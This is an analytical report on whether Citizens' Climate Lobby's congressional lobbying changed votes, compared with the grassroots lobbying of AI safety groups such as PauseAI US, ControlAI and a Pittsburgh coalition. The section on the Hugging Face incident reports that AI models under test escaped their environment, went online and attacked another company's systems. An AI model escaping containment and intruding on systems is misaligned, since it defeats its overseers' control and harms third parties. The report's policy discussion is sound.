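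CCL was one of many supporters of the bill. The American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest farmers' organisation, and the Environmental Defense Fund also backed it, and Stabenow chaired the Senate's agriculture committee by the time it passed. The bill received 92 votes, so few senators probably needed much persuading. Volunteers may have helped by drawing busy offices' attention to a minor bill, which could matter when party leaders choose what to add to a spending law.

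The PROVE IT Act took longer. It requires the Department of Energy to compare the emissions from making certain goods in the United States with those from making them abroad. Congress would need this information to charge importers for pollution. Citizens' Climate Lobby announced in March 2026 that the bill had become law, under the headline "Persistence pays off", and pointed to thousands of messages, calls and meetings in 2022 and 2023. That campaign ended more than two years before the announcement, so it cannot explain why Congress acted when it did, but it may have won early supporters who were still there when the bill had a chance to pass.

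### The Inflation Reduction Act and the 2025 cuts

The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 put about $370 billion into energy and climate, mostly through tax credits and grants for clean power, electric cars and home improvements. It left out the carbon price that CCL had sought, but CCL supported it. The Senate passed the act 51 to 50 and the House 220 to 207, with no Republican votes.

An exact party-line vote is almost no evidence of CCL's influence on individual offices, because party membership alone predicts how every member voted. CCL may have helped convince Democrats that their constituents wanted a climate law. But Joe Manchin, the senator whose vote decided what went into the package, had already rejected CCL's main request.

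Three years later, CCL was defending the act's tax credits. Republicans now controlled Congress and wanted to cut the credits to help pay for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, their 2025 tax and spending law. They also used reconciliation, so they needed no Democratic votes. That spring, conservative volunteers went to Republican offices to argue for the credits. When the House passed a version in May that would gut the credits, CCL said it was "deeply disappointed."

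The final law still ended the tax credit for buying an electric car after September 2025 and the credits for home energy improvements after December. It was easier on wind and solar than the House version, which would have required most new projects to start construction within 60 days to qualify for tax credits. The final law gave them a year, and projects that start later can still qualify if they are running by the end of 2027. Senators also dropped a proposed new tax on wind and solar projects.

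In a fundraising email that December, Bradley (2025), then CCL's interim executive director, claimed that its advocacy from January to June "helped prevent some of the worst cuts" by showing Congress what the credits did for local communities. The timing fits this claim, and John Curtis of Utah, whom CCL's volunteers had known for years, was one of four Republican senators who wrote to their leader in April 2025 to defend the credits. But solar companies, electricity companies and manufacturers with factories in Republican districts were making the same argument and had far more money at stake. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, another of the four, had a decisive vote and used it to bargain over many parts of the bill.

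House Republicans helped less. Those friendliest to CCL's cause supported the credits in a letter but would not defeat their party's main bill over them. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed the letter, led by Andrew Garbarino, the Republican co-chair of the Climate Solutions Caucus. Garbarino missed the May vote on the House bill, and every other signer who took part voted for it. In July, Brian Fitzpatrick was one of two House Republicans to vote against the final law, and he objected to its changes to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

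### The Fix Our Forests Act

The Fix Our Forests Act would speed up thinning, planned burning and other work in national forests by reducing environmental review and limiting lawsuits. CCL supports it because severe wildfires release carbon that forests would otherwise store. The Los Angeles Times article *With support from loggers and (some) environmentalists, Congress unites* (2026) traces the bill to a flight on which Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican and former forester, sat next to Scott Peters and talked about the threat to giant sequoias. They introduced a bill to protect the trees and then expanded it. Peters, now the Democratic co-chair of the Climate Solutions Caucus, said he knew at once that the subject could lead to permitting reform.

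The House passed the bill in January 2025 by 279 votes to 141. Curtis introduced a Senate version in April with Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, and two other senators, and the Senate's agriculture committee approved it in October by 18 votes to 5. Bradley counted the committee vote among CCL's wins for 2025 and said volunteers had published "a flurry" of pieces in the local press aimed at senators who would cast deciding votes. No single senator decided the outcome, since the margin was 13 votes, but the articles could still have helped by winning over Democrats, because the bill will probably need 60 votes on the Senate floor.

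CCL also signed a letter to Senate leaders with 21 other organisations. The Nature Conservancy and the timber industry support the bill, while the Sierra Club and the Center for Biological Diversity oppose it. In *Reckless forestry bill is back and up for Senate consideration*, the Wilderness Society objected that the Senate version exempted logging projects of up to 15.6 square miles from public input and scientific analysis, and cut the time for bringing a lawsuit from six years to 150 days. It also objected that the bill included no money for the Forest Service. CCL addressed the funding objection separately by asking Congress in July 2026 to fund the service fully.

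The bill had not become law by early December 2026. It was awaiting a final Senate vote in September, and press coverage up to 4 December reported no such vote. It lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then. Congress did not include it in that autumn's permitting law, and *Two Permitting Bills Are Better Than One for America's Forests* (Bass, 2026) treated the two as separate bills.

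### The permitting law of December 2026

CCL's largest success is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). Two Republican senators, Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee, released the bill with two Democrats, Sheldon Whitehouse and Martin Heinrich, on 30 September 2026. CCL endorsed it two days later. CCL's Jennifer Tyler said volunteers had been lobbying for these policy ideas since 2022 (Winchester, 2026, *CCL endorses Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*). President Trump signed the bill on 3 December (White House, 2026, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*).

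The law changes how federal agencies review energy and infrastructure projects under several environmental laws, including the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study a project's effects before approving it. Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026) reports a two-year timeline for major reviews and a 150-day limit on many lawsuits. The law also makes it easier for the federal government to approve power lines that cross state borders, the part CCL most wanted. Large data centres will have to pay for the electricity infrastructure they need. Oil and gas companies also gained. According to Aspen Public Radio's *CO senators split on energy permitting bill amid pushback* (2026), the bill removed federal permit requirements for onshore drilling on land the federal government doesn't own, and made it much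 harder for later administrations to cancel approved projects on public land.

Climate groups disagreed about whether the law would reduce emissions. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *BAAJA House* (2026) cites modelling by Resources for the Future and Rhodium Group, two research organisations, to support its claim that emissions will fall. In Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026), Elizabeth Bast of Oil Change International, which campaigns against fossil fuels, replied that even the supporters' modelling showed a minimal benefit. She said emissions in 2040 would be at least 2.1 billion tons above a modest climate goal, and that the law would more likely increase them. The modelling is consistent with both accounts, because a law can lower emissions a little and still leave the country far from its goal. The main disagreement is over how much extra oil and gas the law will allow,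 and how fairly the Trump administration will treat wind and solar projects. If Bast is right on these points, CCL helped to pass a law that makes climate change worse.

Senate support for the permitting bill shrank in the final week, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026). A deal to vote on further amendments collapsed after Oregon's two Democratic senators objected, and changes meant to address Native American tribes' concerns were lost with it. Twenty-one Democrats had voted to limit debate, but only 15 members of the Democratic caucus supported the bill in the final vote. In the House, 46 Democrats voted yes and 11 Republicans voted no, according to *'Huge Legacy Piece for Trump'* (2026), a report on the conservative news site Townhall.

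| Vote | Date in 2026 | For | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, to limit debate | Week of 16 November | 70 | 27 | Holland & Knight |
| Senate, negotiators' amendment | 18 November | 69 | 27 | Holland & Knight |
| Senate, final passage | 19 November | 62 | 33 | Holland & Knight |
| House, to take up the bill | 1 December | 213 | 210 | Common Dreams |
| House, final passage | 1 December | 249 | 176 | Townhall |

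Only one Democrat, Jared Golden of Maine, voted to take up the bill in the House. The other 45 Democrats who voted for final passage had either voted against bringing it to the floor about an hour earlier or not voted. This is normal when the minority party is divided.

CCL's requests were close to what the negotiators were already doing. In spring 2026, CCL's *Ask Your Members of Congress to Work on Clean Energy Permitting Reform* announced that negotiations had restarted and asked supporters to request a comprehensive bipartisan bill. After the Senate passed BAAJA, CCL set a target of 15,000 messages to the House. With eight days left it had reached 12,613, an average of 29 per representative.

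### Who else wanted the permitting law

CCL was a small part of the coalition behind BAAJA. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* lists labour unions, the clean energy industry and fossil fuel groups among the supporters. The American Petroleum Institute, the main oil and gas lobby, endorsed the bill, and Trump campaigned for it on social media. Daly (2026), in *Senate approves controversial bill to speed up permitting reviews*, reports that anger over electricity prices and data centres helped Democrats win the November elections, and Holland & Knight say the result strengthened the Democrats' position in the negotiations. Each of these factors gave senators more reason to vote yes than a July meeting with CCL volunteers did.

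Legislators who explained their votes talked about prices, jobs and clean energy. Peters and Nikki Budzinski, who lead a group of moderate House Democrats, expected lower utility bills and more than 100,000 union jobs. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, argued that natural gas had enjoyed easier permitting than renewables since 2005 and would keep that advantage without the bill. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Trump named the bill's sponsors at the signing. None of the statements that Townhall quotes mentions CCL, but this is weak evidence against CCL's influence, because politicians rarely say that a lobby group persuaded them.

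Comparing two senators from the same state is a better test, because they have the same constituents and the same CCL volunteers can visit both. If contact with volunteers strongly affected the vote, two Democratic senators from the same state should have voted alike more often than chance would produce, but they didn't. Twenty-two states had two senators in the Democratic caucus. According to the list of Democratic yes votes in Common Dreams' *15 Senate Democrats Help Republicans Pass 'Giant Giveaway to Big Tech'*, both senators voted yes in Michigan and Rhode Island, only one did in nine states, and neither did in the other 11. Assigning the same 13 yes votes at random among these 44 senators would also split about nine pairs on average.

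Colorado was one of the nine states whose senators split. John Hickenlooper voted yes and called the bill a "golden opportunity" to make energy cheaper, though he admitted it was imperfect. Michael Bennet voted no. He supported permitting reform but said the bill did too little to let tribes protect their cultural sites, according to KUNC's *A 'golden opportunity' or 'fatally-flawed'* (2026). Twenty-nine Colorado organisations had warned about the bill in a letter, so Hickenlooper also voted against considerable local lobbying. In Nevada, Catherine Cortez Masto voted no over the bill's tribal consultation provisions, while Jacky Rosen tried to remove those provisions, failed and voted yes. KTNV's *Nevada senators divided on permitting reform bill* (2026) quotes Rosen as saying that she could not squander the chance to lower energy costs.

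These pairs suggest that CCL's visits did not decide how senators voted, but they don't rule out an effect. One senator's liaison may have had a much closer relationship with the senator's office than the other's did. CCL could check this in its private records.

CCL may have been most useful to Democrats who already leaned towards voting for the bill. Most environmental groups opposed it, and the president of Friends of the Earth said that senators who voted for it should be ashamed. A Democrat facing that criticism could point to a climate group with volunteers in the state that supported the bill. That would be a contribution the oil industry could not have made, though there is no evidence of how many Democrats needed that support.

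Opponents claim credit in the same way. Bast said that collective pressure had convinced the vast majority of Democrats to oppose the bill, and CCL could cite the Democrats who voted yes as evidence of its own persuasion. Neither group knows how those members would have voted without its efforts.

### Why lobbying and favourable votes occur together

CCL's evidence of its influence consists mainly of its own counts of meetings, messages and articles, along with the outcome. The evidence on these laws includes no independent evaluation that isolates CCL's effect. Even comparing a full list of the offices CCL met with how their members voted could easily mislead.

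Suppose that 100 members vote on a bill CCL supports, and that lobbying has no effect. Half represent districts where many people worry about climate change, and 80 per cent of them vote yes. Of the other half, 20 per cent vote yes. CCL has more volunteers in the first group of districts, so it meets with 45 of those 50 offices and only 25 of the other 50.

| | Climate-worried districts | Other districts | Total | Share voting yes |
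|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices CCL met | 45 | 25 | 70 | |
| of which voted yes | 36 | 5 | 41 | 59% |
| Offices CCL did not meet | 5 | 25 | 30 | |
| of which voted yes | 4 | 5 | 9 | 30% |

Members whose offices met with CCL were twice as likely to vote yes, but the meetings changed nothing. District opinion produced both the volunteers and the votes. The same may be true of the forests bill. The Los Angeles Times reported that about half of House Democrats from Western states voted for it, compared with about a quarter of those from elsewhere. Living with wildfires gives people a reason to join a climate group and gives their representatives a reason to vote for a wildfire bill.

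CCL's choice of requests can also make it look more influential. It moved from a carbon fee that few Republicans would support to bills that already had sponsors from both parties, so its record of laws passed would have improved even if its influence had stayed the same. Groups also lobby hardest when a vote is near, as CCL did after the Senate passed BAAJA, so heavy lobbying often comes just before a success that was already likely.

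In a convincing test, the amount of lobbying an office received could not depend on its district. CCL could list the offices that seemed undecided, choose half at random for extra meetings and letters, and compare the votes. Political scientists have run experiments like this on state legislators. In Congress, CCL would have to hold back effort from some offices during a campaign it wanted to win. It also tries to keep a liaison with every member, so it could only compare more contact with less.

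The sample would also be small. With 100 undecided offices split into two halves and about even odds of a yes vote, chance alone would often produce a gap of 10 percentage points between the halves. The extra lobbying would have to shift support by about 20 points before anyone could be confident that it had worked. A five-point shift would almost certainly go undetected, though it could decide a House vote as close as the 213 to 210 that brought BAAJA to the floor.

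## PauseAI US and its training for meetings with Congress

Several groups now send volunteers to talk to Congress about AI, and the PauseAI US program is the most similar to CCL's lobby day. PauseAI US recruits people around the country, trains them to speak with congressional staff and takes them to Washington to meet with their own legislators' offices. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on animal welfare, founded the group and directs it with a small staff.

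PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3) charity, like CCL's sister organization Citizens' Climate Education, so it faces the same legal limit on lobbying. It has to choose carefully which bills to spend its small lobbying budget on.

### The demand for a treaty

PauseAI US wants governments to sign a treaty that pauses the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems at any given time) until it is safe to continue. It argues that nobody building these systems yet knows what they are doing, so developers should wait until someone does. PauseAI US thinks legislators and the public can understand this argument more easily than technical proposals for making AI safe, and that those proposals give people outside the field nothing to do.

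PauseAI US thinks it can be useful without winning a treaty. It expects to do most of its good by shifting the "Overton window", the range of policies people consider open to serious discussion, so that strong regulation starts to look moderate. CCL instead chose a carbon fee because it hoped both parties might already accept one. PauseAI US's approach makes its meetings harder to judge, since an office that refuses to support a treaty may still have become slightly more open to regulation, which is hard to measure.

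Asking Congress for a treaty is also awkward, because the president negotiates treaties and the Senate approves them by a two-thirds vote. House members can speak in favour of a treaty but cannot vote on it. PauseAI US has therefore also campaigned for federal and state safeguards on frontier AI since at least April 2025.

### The break with PauseAI

PauseAI US shares its name with PauseAI, an international organization that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in May 2023. By September 2025 PauseAI had more than 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. It makes almost the same demand as PauseAI US, calling for a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people can build them safely and "keep them under democratic control".

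PauseAI and PauseAI US were always separate legal bodies, but they worked together. In 2024 Meindertsma oversaw a PauseAI US project that Elmore sponsored, and in February 2026 PauseAI still listed Elmore among the leaders of its national chapters. By September 2026 PauseAI had publicly withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership.

They fell out over how to treat people who work at AI companies or cooperate with them. Elmore condemns such people by name, including researchers who say they joined a company to make its systems safer. In Shapira's podcast interview *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Elmore accused several respected figures in AI safety, including her host, of selling out.

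PauseAI gave two reasons for the break. It accepts criticism of harmful actions but regards attacks on people's character as contrary to its commitment to nonviolence, and it thinks a movement cannot win by vilifying the people it wants to negotiate with. It had already taken this position in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, published after attacks on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his home. Some observers suspected that money was also a factor, because donors who disliked Elmore's posts were reluctant to fund anything called PauseAI.

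Before the break, Elmore had defended the practice on her blog, arguing that anyone who holds back from criticising the builders of dangerous AI puts those people's comfort ahead of everyone else's safety. As one critic summarised her case, the situation is an emergency, polite criticism is too easy to ignore, an angry confrontation can be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and the call-outs bring in donations and recruits. Others who dislike her manner still objected to PauseAI's reasoning. They thought it absurd to call criticism of character a form of violence, since people ordinarily judge character by actions and need to be able to say that a company's leader cannot be trusted.

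The quarrel is mostly about AI companies and researchers, whereas CCL's rule against attacks protects legislators and candidates. Still, even if a PauseAI US volunteer is courteous in a congressional office, a staffer who looks up the group may find its director being harsh online. The shared name has also confused recruits. One British volunteer hesitated to join PauseAI's UK group after assuming the whole network approved of Elmore's approach.

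### The lobbying guide

Felix De Simone, PauseAI US's organising director, wrote the *US Lobbying Guide* published on the website of PauseAI, the international body. The guide takes people who have never lobbied through four steps.

The first step is to book a meeting. Every voter in a state can approach three offices, those of one representative and two senators. De Simone tells volunteers to request a meeting four to six weeks ahead, using the form on the legislator's website or else writing or calling. He advises them to call if they get no answer within two weeks. He prefers an in-person meeting with the Washington office, then a video meeting with that office, then a meeting with the district office.

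Volunteers then look for anything the legislator has said about AI, check the legislator's committee seats and sponsored bills, and work out how the legislator's priorities connect with AI. A member who cares about labour may worry about job losses, and one who cares about national security may worry about who could misuse the technology.

The third step is the meeting itself, for which De Simone gives a half-hour agenda:

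- Introductions take five minutes, and the volunteer thanks the staffer.
- The volunteer spends ten minutes on the problem, told as a story with a personal part. The sample speaker is a parent afraid for a child's future.
- The request takes five minutes. In the example, the volunteer asks the member to cosponsor a bill, which has a placeholder for a number, requiring outside evaluation of powerful AI systems.
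- The last ten minutes go to questions about the legislator's views and priorities.

After the meeting, the volunteer sends a thank-you email the same day that repeats the request, writes again two weeks later, and seeks another meeting after four weeks or more if there is something to discuss. De Simone also suggests bringing people from different backgrounds, leaving a two-page summary, and meeting at least one or two weeks before any vote the volunteer hopes to influence.

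The agenda's weak point is that volunteers explain the problem and make their request before they ask the staffer anything, so a worry about China or jobs may come up only after the request. CCL's volunteers state their request early, spend most of the meeting on the office's concerns and then ask again. Still, De Simone's version is probably easier for nervous beginners because they can rehearse the first twenty minutes.

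### The April 2026 conference

According to PauseAI US's *PauseCon US*, the group's first nationwide conference on grassroots lobbying would run from 11 to 14 April 2026 in Washington. Volunteers would train all day on Sunday, meet congressional offices on Monday, protest outside the Capitol that afternoon, and hold any remaining meetings on Tuesday.

*Reflections on PauseCon 2026* is an account by a sympathetic participant from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to build superhuman AI. De Simone had arranged meetings for at least 60 people, but he could not get one with every office. Volunteers dropped in on some of the remaining offices to leave material and ask for a contact.

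Everyone was to begin by asking the legislator to support a global treaty and to speak publicly about the risk of human extinction. The third, more moderate request was to support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal had introduced the previous September. Volunteers also had requests for members of particular committees, such as asking those who deal with foreign affairs for a hearing on a treaty. These were little use to the participant, whose legislators were all Democrats and had little influence on committees that Republicans controlled.

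The trainers prepared volunteers for the objection that China would keep developing AI regardless of a pause. They taught volunteers to answer that China does not want to lose control of AI either, that enemies reached agreements during the Cold War, and that governments could verify a pause because the supply chain for advanced chips has many bottlenecks. Connor Leahy, a guest speaker who runs the AI company Conjecture, suggested saying "multilateral agreement" instead of "treaty", because the Senate has to ratify treaties. The participant thought this was better advice for a think-tank expert than for a worried constituent.

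The organisers taught polite, professional conversation in the workshop. Elmore, however, called for "moralizing, confrontational advocacy" in a talk, and the participant noticed that this conflicted with the workshop. The protest attracted little attention from passers-by, and the participant valued it mainly for the solidarity it gave the volunteers. CCL's programme for its July 2026 lobby day included no protest.

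Nobody at the office of Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey was free to see the group. The participant met alone with staff of Representative Donald Norcross of New Jersey. De Simone and the participant also went to the office of Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso, on behalf of a constituent who couldn't attend. Escobar was held up by a vote and only had time to say hello. The participant found it hard to tell how well the meetings had gone, since staffers are polite to everyone as part of the job.

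### Comparison with CCL's procedure

The table sets the guide and the April conference beside CCL's lobby day and the work of its liaisons.

| Step | CCL | PauseAI US | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | Liaisons and staff book for everyone | Volunteers book their own; De Simone booked for the conference | Matches at the conference |
| Research | The team studies the legislator and fills in a written plan | The volunteer studies committees, bills and statements | Matches |
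| Who attends | A team with assigned roles and at least one constituent | One person or several, usually constituents | Differs |
| Order of the meeting | Request, discussion, request again | Story, request, questions | Differs |
| Smaller request | A supporting ask if the office declines | The AI Risk Evaluation Act | Matches |
| Thanks | At the start, then a card | At the start and end, then an email | Matches |
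| Follow-up | Within a day or two, with notes in a shared log | Same day, two weeks, four weeks or more | Matches, except for the log |
| Continuing contact | A named liaison for each office | No such post in the guide | Missing |
| Calendar | Lobbying rounds in spring, summer and autumn | One national conference so far | Missing |
| Agreed bill | One primary ask, nationally agreed | A placeholder in the guide; a treaty first at the conference | Missing |

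The lack of liaisons is probably the most serious gap. At the conference, one local organiser described pursuing his representative's office for weeks until he persuaded it, which is much what a liaison does. But nobody has to take over from him if he stops. PauseAI US asks its volunteer group leaders for five to ten hours a week, and district meetings are only one of their duties. Without a shared record of what each office said, a successor would have to start again.

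The fixed calendar gives volunteers who have never met a reason to act in the same week. De Simone's guide sets a schedule for each volunteer individually, so offices hear from them at different times.

The difference over bills is smaller than it looks, because CCL's volunteers also had no bill number to offer for their primary ask in July 2026, a permitting package that negotiators had not yet published. But senators in both parties were already writing that package, while PauseAI US's main request had no such negotiations behind it. PauseAI US's third request was for an existing bill, which had been stuck in the Senate Commerce Committee for some time.

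### Where the method came from

De Simone learned to lobby on environmental campaigns. According to PauseAI US's *Gov't Action Kit* (2024), a proposal to send politicians books and other material about AI, he led grassroots campaigns in Michigan, Massachusetts and California and organised groups of more than 40 volunteers. He wrote in November 2024 that he had met with about 60 state legislative offices in two of those campaigns. Massachusetts passed a clean energy law and California passed a law protecting pollinators, despite opposition from the fossil fuel and pesticide industries.

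He doesn't mention CCL or RESULTS in the guide or in that account, and neither appears in the proposal. His earlier work is enough to explain how he knew what to do. So although PauseAI US resembles CCL, these documents contain no evidence that it drew on CCL's model.

Such practices are common in American advocacy. Move to Amend's *We the People Wednesdays* (2026) describes the group's visits to more than 60 House and Senate offices to seek support for a constitutional amendment ending corporations' constitutional rights. Its organisers asked for cosponsors and urged supporters at home to follow up. Short meetings with congressional staff also push groups towards the same routine, since half an hour allows little more than introducing the subject, making a request and leaving something to read.

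### Meetings and results

De Simone's November 2024 account is also the most detailed description of the group's early lobbying. PauseAI US (2024) was asking for donations at the time because it had money only until the end of the year. De Simone had been in Washington since August and had spoken to 16 congressional offices in both parties, focusing on members of committees that deal with technology. Many offices had never heard that people might lose control of AI. He wrote that they were more receptive than one might expect, occasionally even to a pause.

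He found that wording mattered. He presented a pause as a way to innovate safely, compared AI with aviation and nuclear power, and described superintelligence as a doomsday device that would be dangerous whoever built it. He planned to speak with more than 50 additional offices over the next six months and to hold briefings for staff. He gave this account while explaining to donors why his work deserved support, and a staffer's interest in an unfamiliar subject is much weaker than a commitment.

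PauseAI US had been more candid two months earlier in its *Gov't Action Kit* proposal, which said the group "hasn't had all that much success with grassroots lobbying". Its volunteers and their allies abroad had met dozens of politicians, with mixed results, and no government had enacted what they wanted. The proposal attributed this to the message, which it described as a very tough sell.

By late October 2026, PauseAI US counted 194 meetings with lawmakers, more than 5,000 calls and emails, and more than 50 local groups in 25 states. In April it had hoped to grow from about 30 local groups to about 75 during the year. It doesn't say how many different offices the 194 meetings reached or how many involved a legislator in person. CCL holds more than twice that many meetings on a single lobby day. PauseAI US also doesn't publish how many volunteers it has trained. The nearest figure is the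 60 or more people who had meetings at the conference, though some local groups also run their own training, such as PauseAI Phoenix's *Action workshop*.

PauseAI US has had trouble counting its calls. Supporters had to go through several steps to make a call and then report it on an online form, so the group was trying to raise $10,000 for software that would record calls automatically. In that appeal, it said about 500 calls had helped to stop Congress from blocking state AI laws. PauseAI made a similar claim about a ten-year ban on state regulation in the 2025 tax and spending bill, which senators removed by 99 votes to 1 after volunteers "and others" contacted them. Five hundred calls would be five per senator. They may have helped to show that the ban was unpopular, but they cannot have decided a 99-to-1 vote.

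## Local AI safety chapters and coalitions

PauseAI US trains volunteers from across the country but doesn't assign anyone to a particular congressional office. Max Blair, an oboist in the Pittsburgh Symphony, has taken on that role himself as a volunteer. He started the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition in February 2026 and spends two to six hours a week on it. He keeps in regular contact with the staff of one House member, much as a CCL liaison would. Two larger organisations, ControlAI and Humans in Control, also recruit local volunteers but give them different work.

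### The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition

Unlike a CCL chapter, which recruits individuals, Blair recruits organisations to show legislators that many kinds of constituents worry about AI. The League of Women Voters of Greater Pittsburgh and the city's musicians' union joined early. Recruitment then slowed, and Blair isn't sure why. He had expected to need at least fifteen organisations before an office would take him seriously, but AI safety advocates from outside the city encouraged him to start lobbying anyway. He found that a small coalition gave him enough credibility to get a hearing.

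The musicians' union is probably Blair's own, which would make it an easy first recruit. Someone in another city could start the same way, through a workplace or a club. But a group's officers can often commit it to a coalition without asking the members, so an office can't tell from a list of organisations how many voters care.

The coalition needed little preparation. Blair made a simple website listing its members and wrote a short document for prospective members on its mission, priorities and structure. Others had organised in the city before him. PauseAI Pittsburgh's *Stand with Humanity* (2025) advertised an evening at the main public library in August 2025 for people to contact government officials about AI.

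He also used the local press, as CCL's volunteers do. On 19 April 2026, he published a commentary in PublicSource, a Pittsburgh news site, objecting to a business group's description of Pittsburgh as "the Steel and AI city". He called for federal legislation and an international treaty on frontier AI, and cited an Ipsos poll in which 66 per cent of Americans said AI development needs to slow down. Unlike a typical letter from a CCL volunteer, the commentary names no member of Congress.

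Blair recommends getting a first meeting by phoning the district office and asking to come in person. He says offices can often find a time within a week, although one local office had still not answered him when he described his work. A senator's AI staffer works in Washington, so he suggests using the district meeting to get that person's contact details, then arranging a video call. He thinks a new organiser who avoided his mistakes could go from starting a coalition to a first meeting in about a month.

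The first staffer he met already worried about AI and had been urging the House member to take the risk of human extinction more seriously. The member usually replied that he needed to see that his constituents considered it a top priority. In CCL's terms, the issue was not yet salient in the district. The coalition exists to change that, but a few local groups cannot show that a whole district considers the issue a top priority. The Ipsos poll can't either, since people may want slower AI development without letting it affect their vote.

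Blair asked the member to work towards an international treaty, offering a model from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute while stressing that experts would have to settle the details. He also asked for a "sense of the House" resolution, a formal statement of opinion with no legal force, in favour of a treaty on frontier AI. A House member can introduce and vote on a resolution, but not a treaty.

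Blair hopes such a resolution would signal to China that the United States is willing to cooperate, and would show voters which politicians support a treaty. Conservative groups similarly wanted the 2018 vote on Scalise's anti-carbon-tax resolution in order to put members on record. But if the House rejected Blair's resolution, China would have evidence that Americans were unwilling to cooperate, and members who voted no might find it harder to change their minds later.

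### The Hugging Face incident as an occasion for lobbying

Blair's second meeting followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI models when they broke out of the test environment, connected to the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, took part in the attack.

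Blair already knew someone in the House member's office, so he could send press coverage and analysis of the incident straight away. This led to a meeting with the legislative assistant who covers AI, where they discussed extinction risk in more depth. Blair says the assistant has appreciated his updates since then and wants to stay in touch.

His explanation of why this worked is plausible. A legislative assistant cannot follow every development in AI, so a constituent who sends reliable material at the right moment saves the assistant time. Blair expects more incidents in which developers lose control of AI systems, and argues that volunteers should get to know the offices before the next one. CCL depends less on events, since its lobby days bring volunteers back whether or not there has been a recent wildfire or flood.

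But the Hugging Face incident was unusually big news, so the assistant might have wanted a meeting even without the earlier contact. By September, members of Congress who had no connection with the coalition were also responding to the incident. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that Josh Hawley told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee he oversees is investigating the attack, and that Richard Blumenthal wrote to the company asking for information.

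Besides the incident, a warning from Jacob Coxon alarmed Congress that week, according to the Hindustan Times article. Coxon had just left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were building systems they would not be able to control. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in the article, said most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. If he is right, a warning from inside the industry may move legislators more than a visit from a worried musician. But unlike Coxon, who could warn all of Congress at once, Blair could answer one assistant's questions over several months.

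Greater attention did not bring quick agreement. President Trump rejected new guardrails in mid-September, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that emergency regulation would make the United States lose the race with China. The Straits Times reported that no AI bill in the House seemed close to becoming law before members left to campaign.

Blair says the coalition's work has not yet led to a law or a public statement by a legislator. He calls his early results promising but notes that they come from a single case. At two to six hours a week, the work from February to July took between 50 and 150 hours, which went to the coalition and to a working relationship with one office. That is a small amount of time for a volunteer group, but whether it was worthwhile depends on what the House member eventually does.

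Blair is effectively a liaison, but he has no backup and no shared record of meetings that a successor could use. His public account of the coalition repeats what the first staffer told him about the House member, whereas CCL forbids its own volunteers to repeat such remarks. He doesn't name the office, but few House members represent the Pittsburgh area, so it would not be hard to guess. His openness helps other organisers learn from him, but it could make the next staffer more guarded.

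### ControlAI's Citizens Chapters

ControlAI is a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded to campaign for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligent AI, which it defines as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. Connor Leahy, who directs ControlAI's American work, spoke at PauseAI US's April conference. ControlAI says that since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff and helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials.

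ControlAI describes its local groups, called Citizens Chapters, as "social, welcoming spaces" where people who share its concerns can meet and have more influence. It also offers them in Canada. The invitation lists no regular tasks for members, no chapter or membership numbers, and no results from the chapters, which makes them hard to compare with CCL's.

ControlAI has an online tool that helps supporters write to their representatives. Its *How to Help* tells citizens to start by finding their representative's contact details, and offers a call with the organisation to those who have contacted more than five public officials. The call rewards people who have already shown initiative, whereas CCL trains its volunteers before their first meeting.

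ControlAI also supplied the script for *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a page on 5 Calls, a website that helps people call Congress. Callers give their name and town and ask their representative to cosponsor the bill, H.R. 9917. It would require AI companies to be able to slow down or shut off their models, to report serious safety incidents, and to submit systems for testing before release. Like CCL's primary ask, the script contains one request that an office can answer with a yes or no.

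The bill falls well short of the ban ControlAI wants. ControlAI says it doesn't support policies that don't address the extinction risk, such as a halt to building data centres, so it presumably thinks a way to shut systems down does address it. CCL made a similar compromise by offering legislators a smaller request alongside its carbon bill.

A closer match is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. The bill would also pause advanced AI until adequate safety measures exist. *Congress*, a petition from the environmental group Food & Water Watch, asks legislators to sponsor it. *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (Ji, 2026) quotes TIME as reporting that ControlAI "consulted on" the bill. Ji is hostile to ControlAI and had to correct the article's headline, which overstated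 the group's role. Consulting on a bill's text is work for policy staff, so it isn't evidence of what the chapters have achieved.

ControlAI's paid staff also maintain its contact with Congress. *Policy Advisor / Senior Policy Advisor*, an advertisement for one of its first American jobs, says the adviser will email legislative staff, hold meetings and improve briefing materials, with a focus on Republican members and national security specialists. ControlAI does not assign chapter members to congressional offices. Its staff, unlike CCL's, hold the briefings, while volunteers provide evidence that constituents care.

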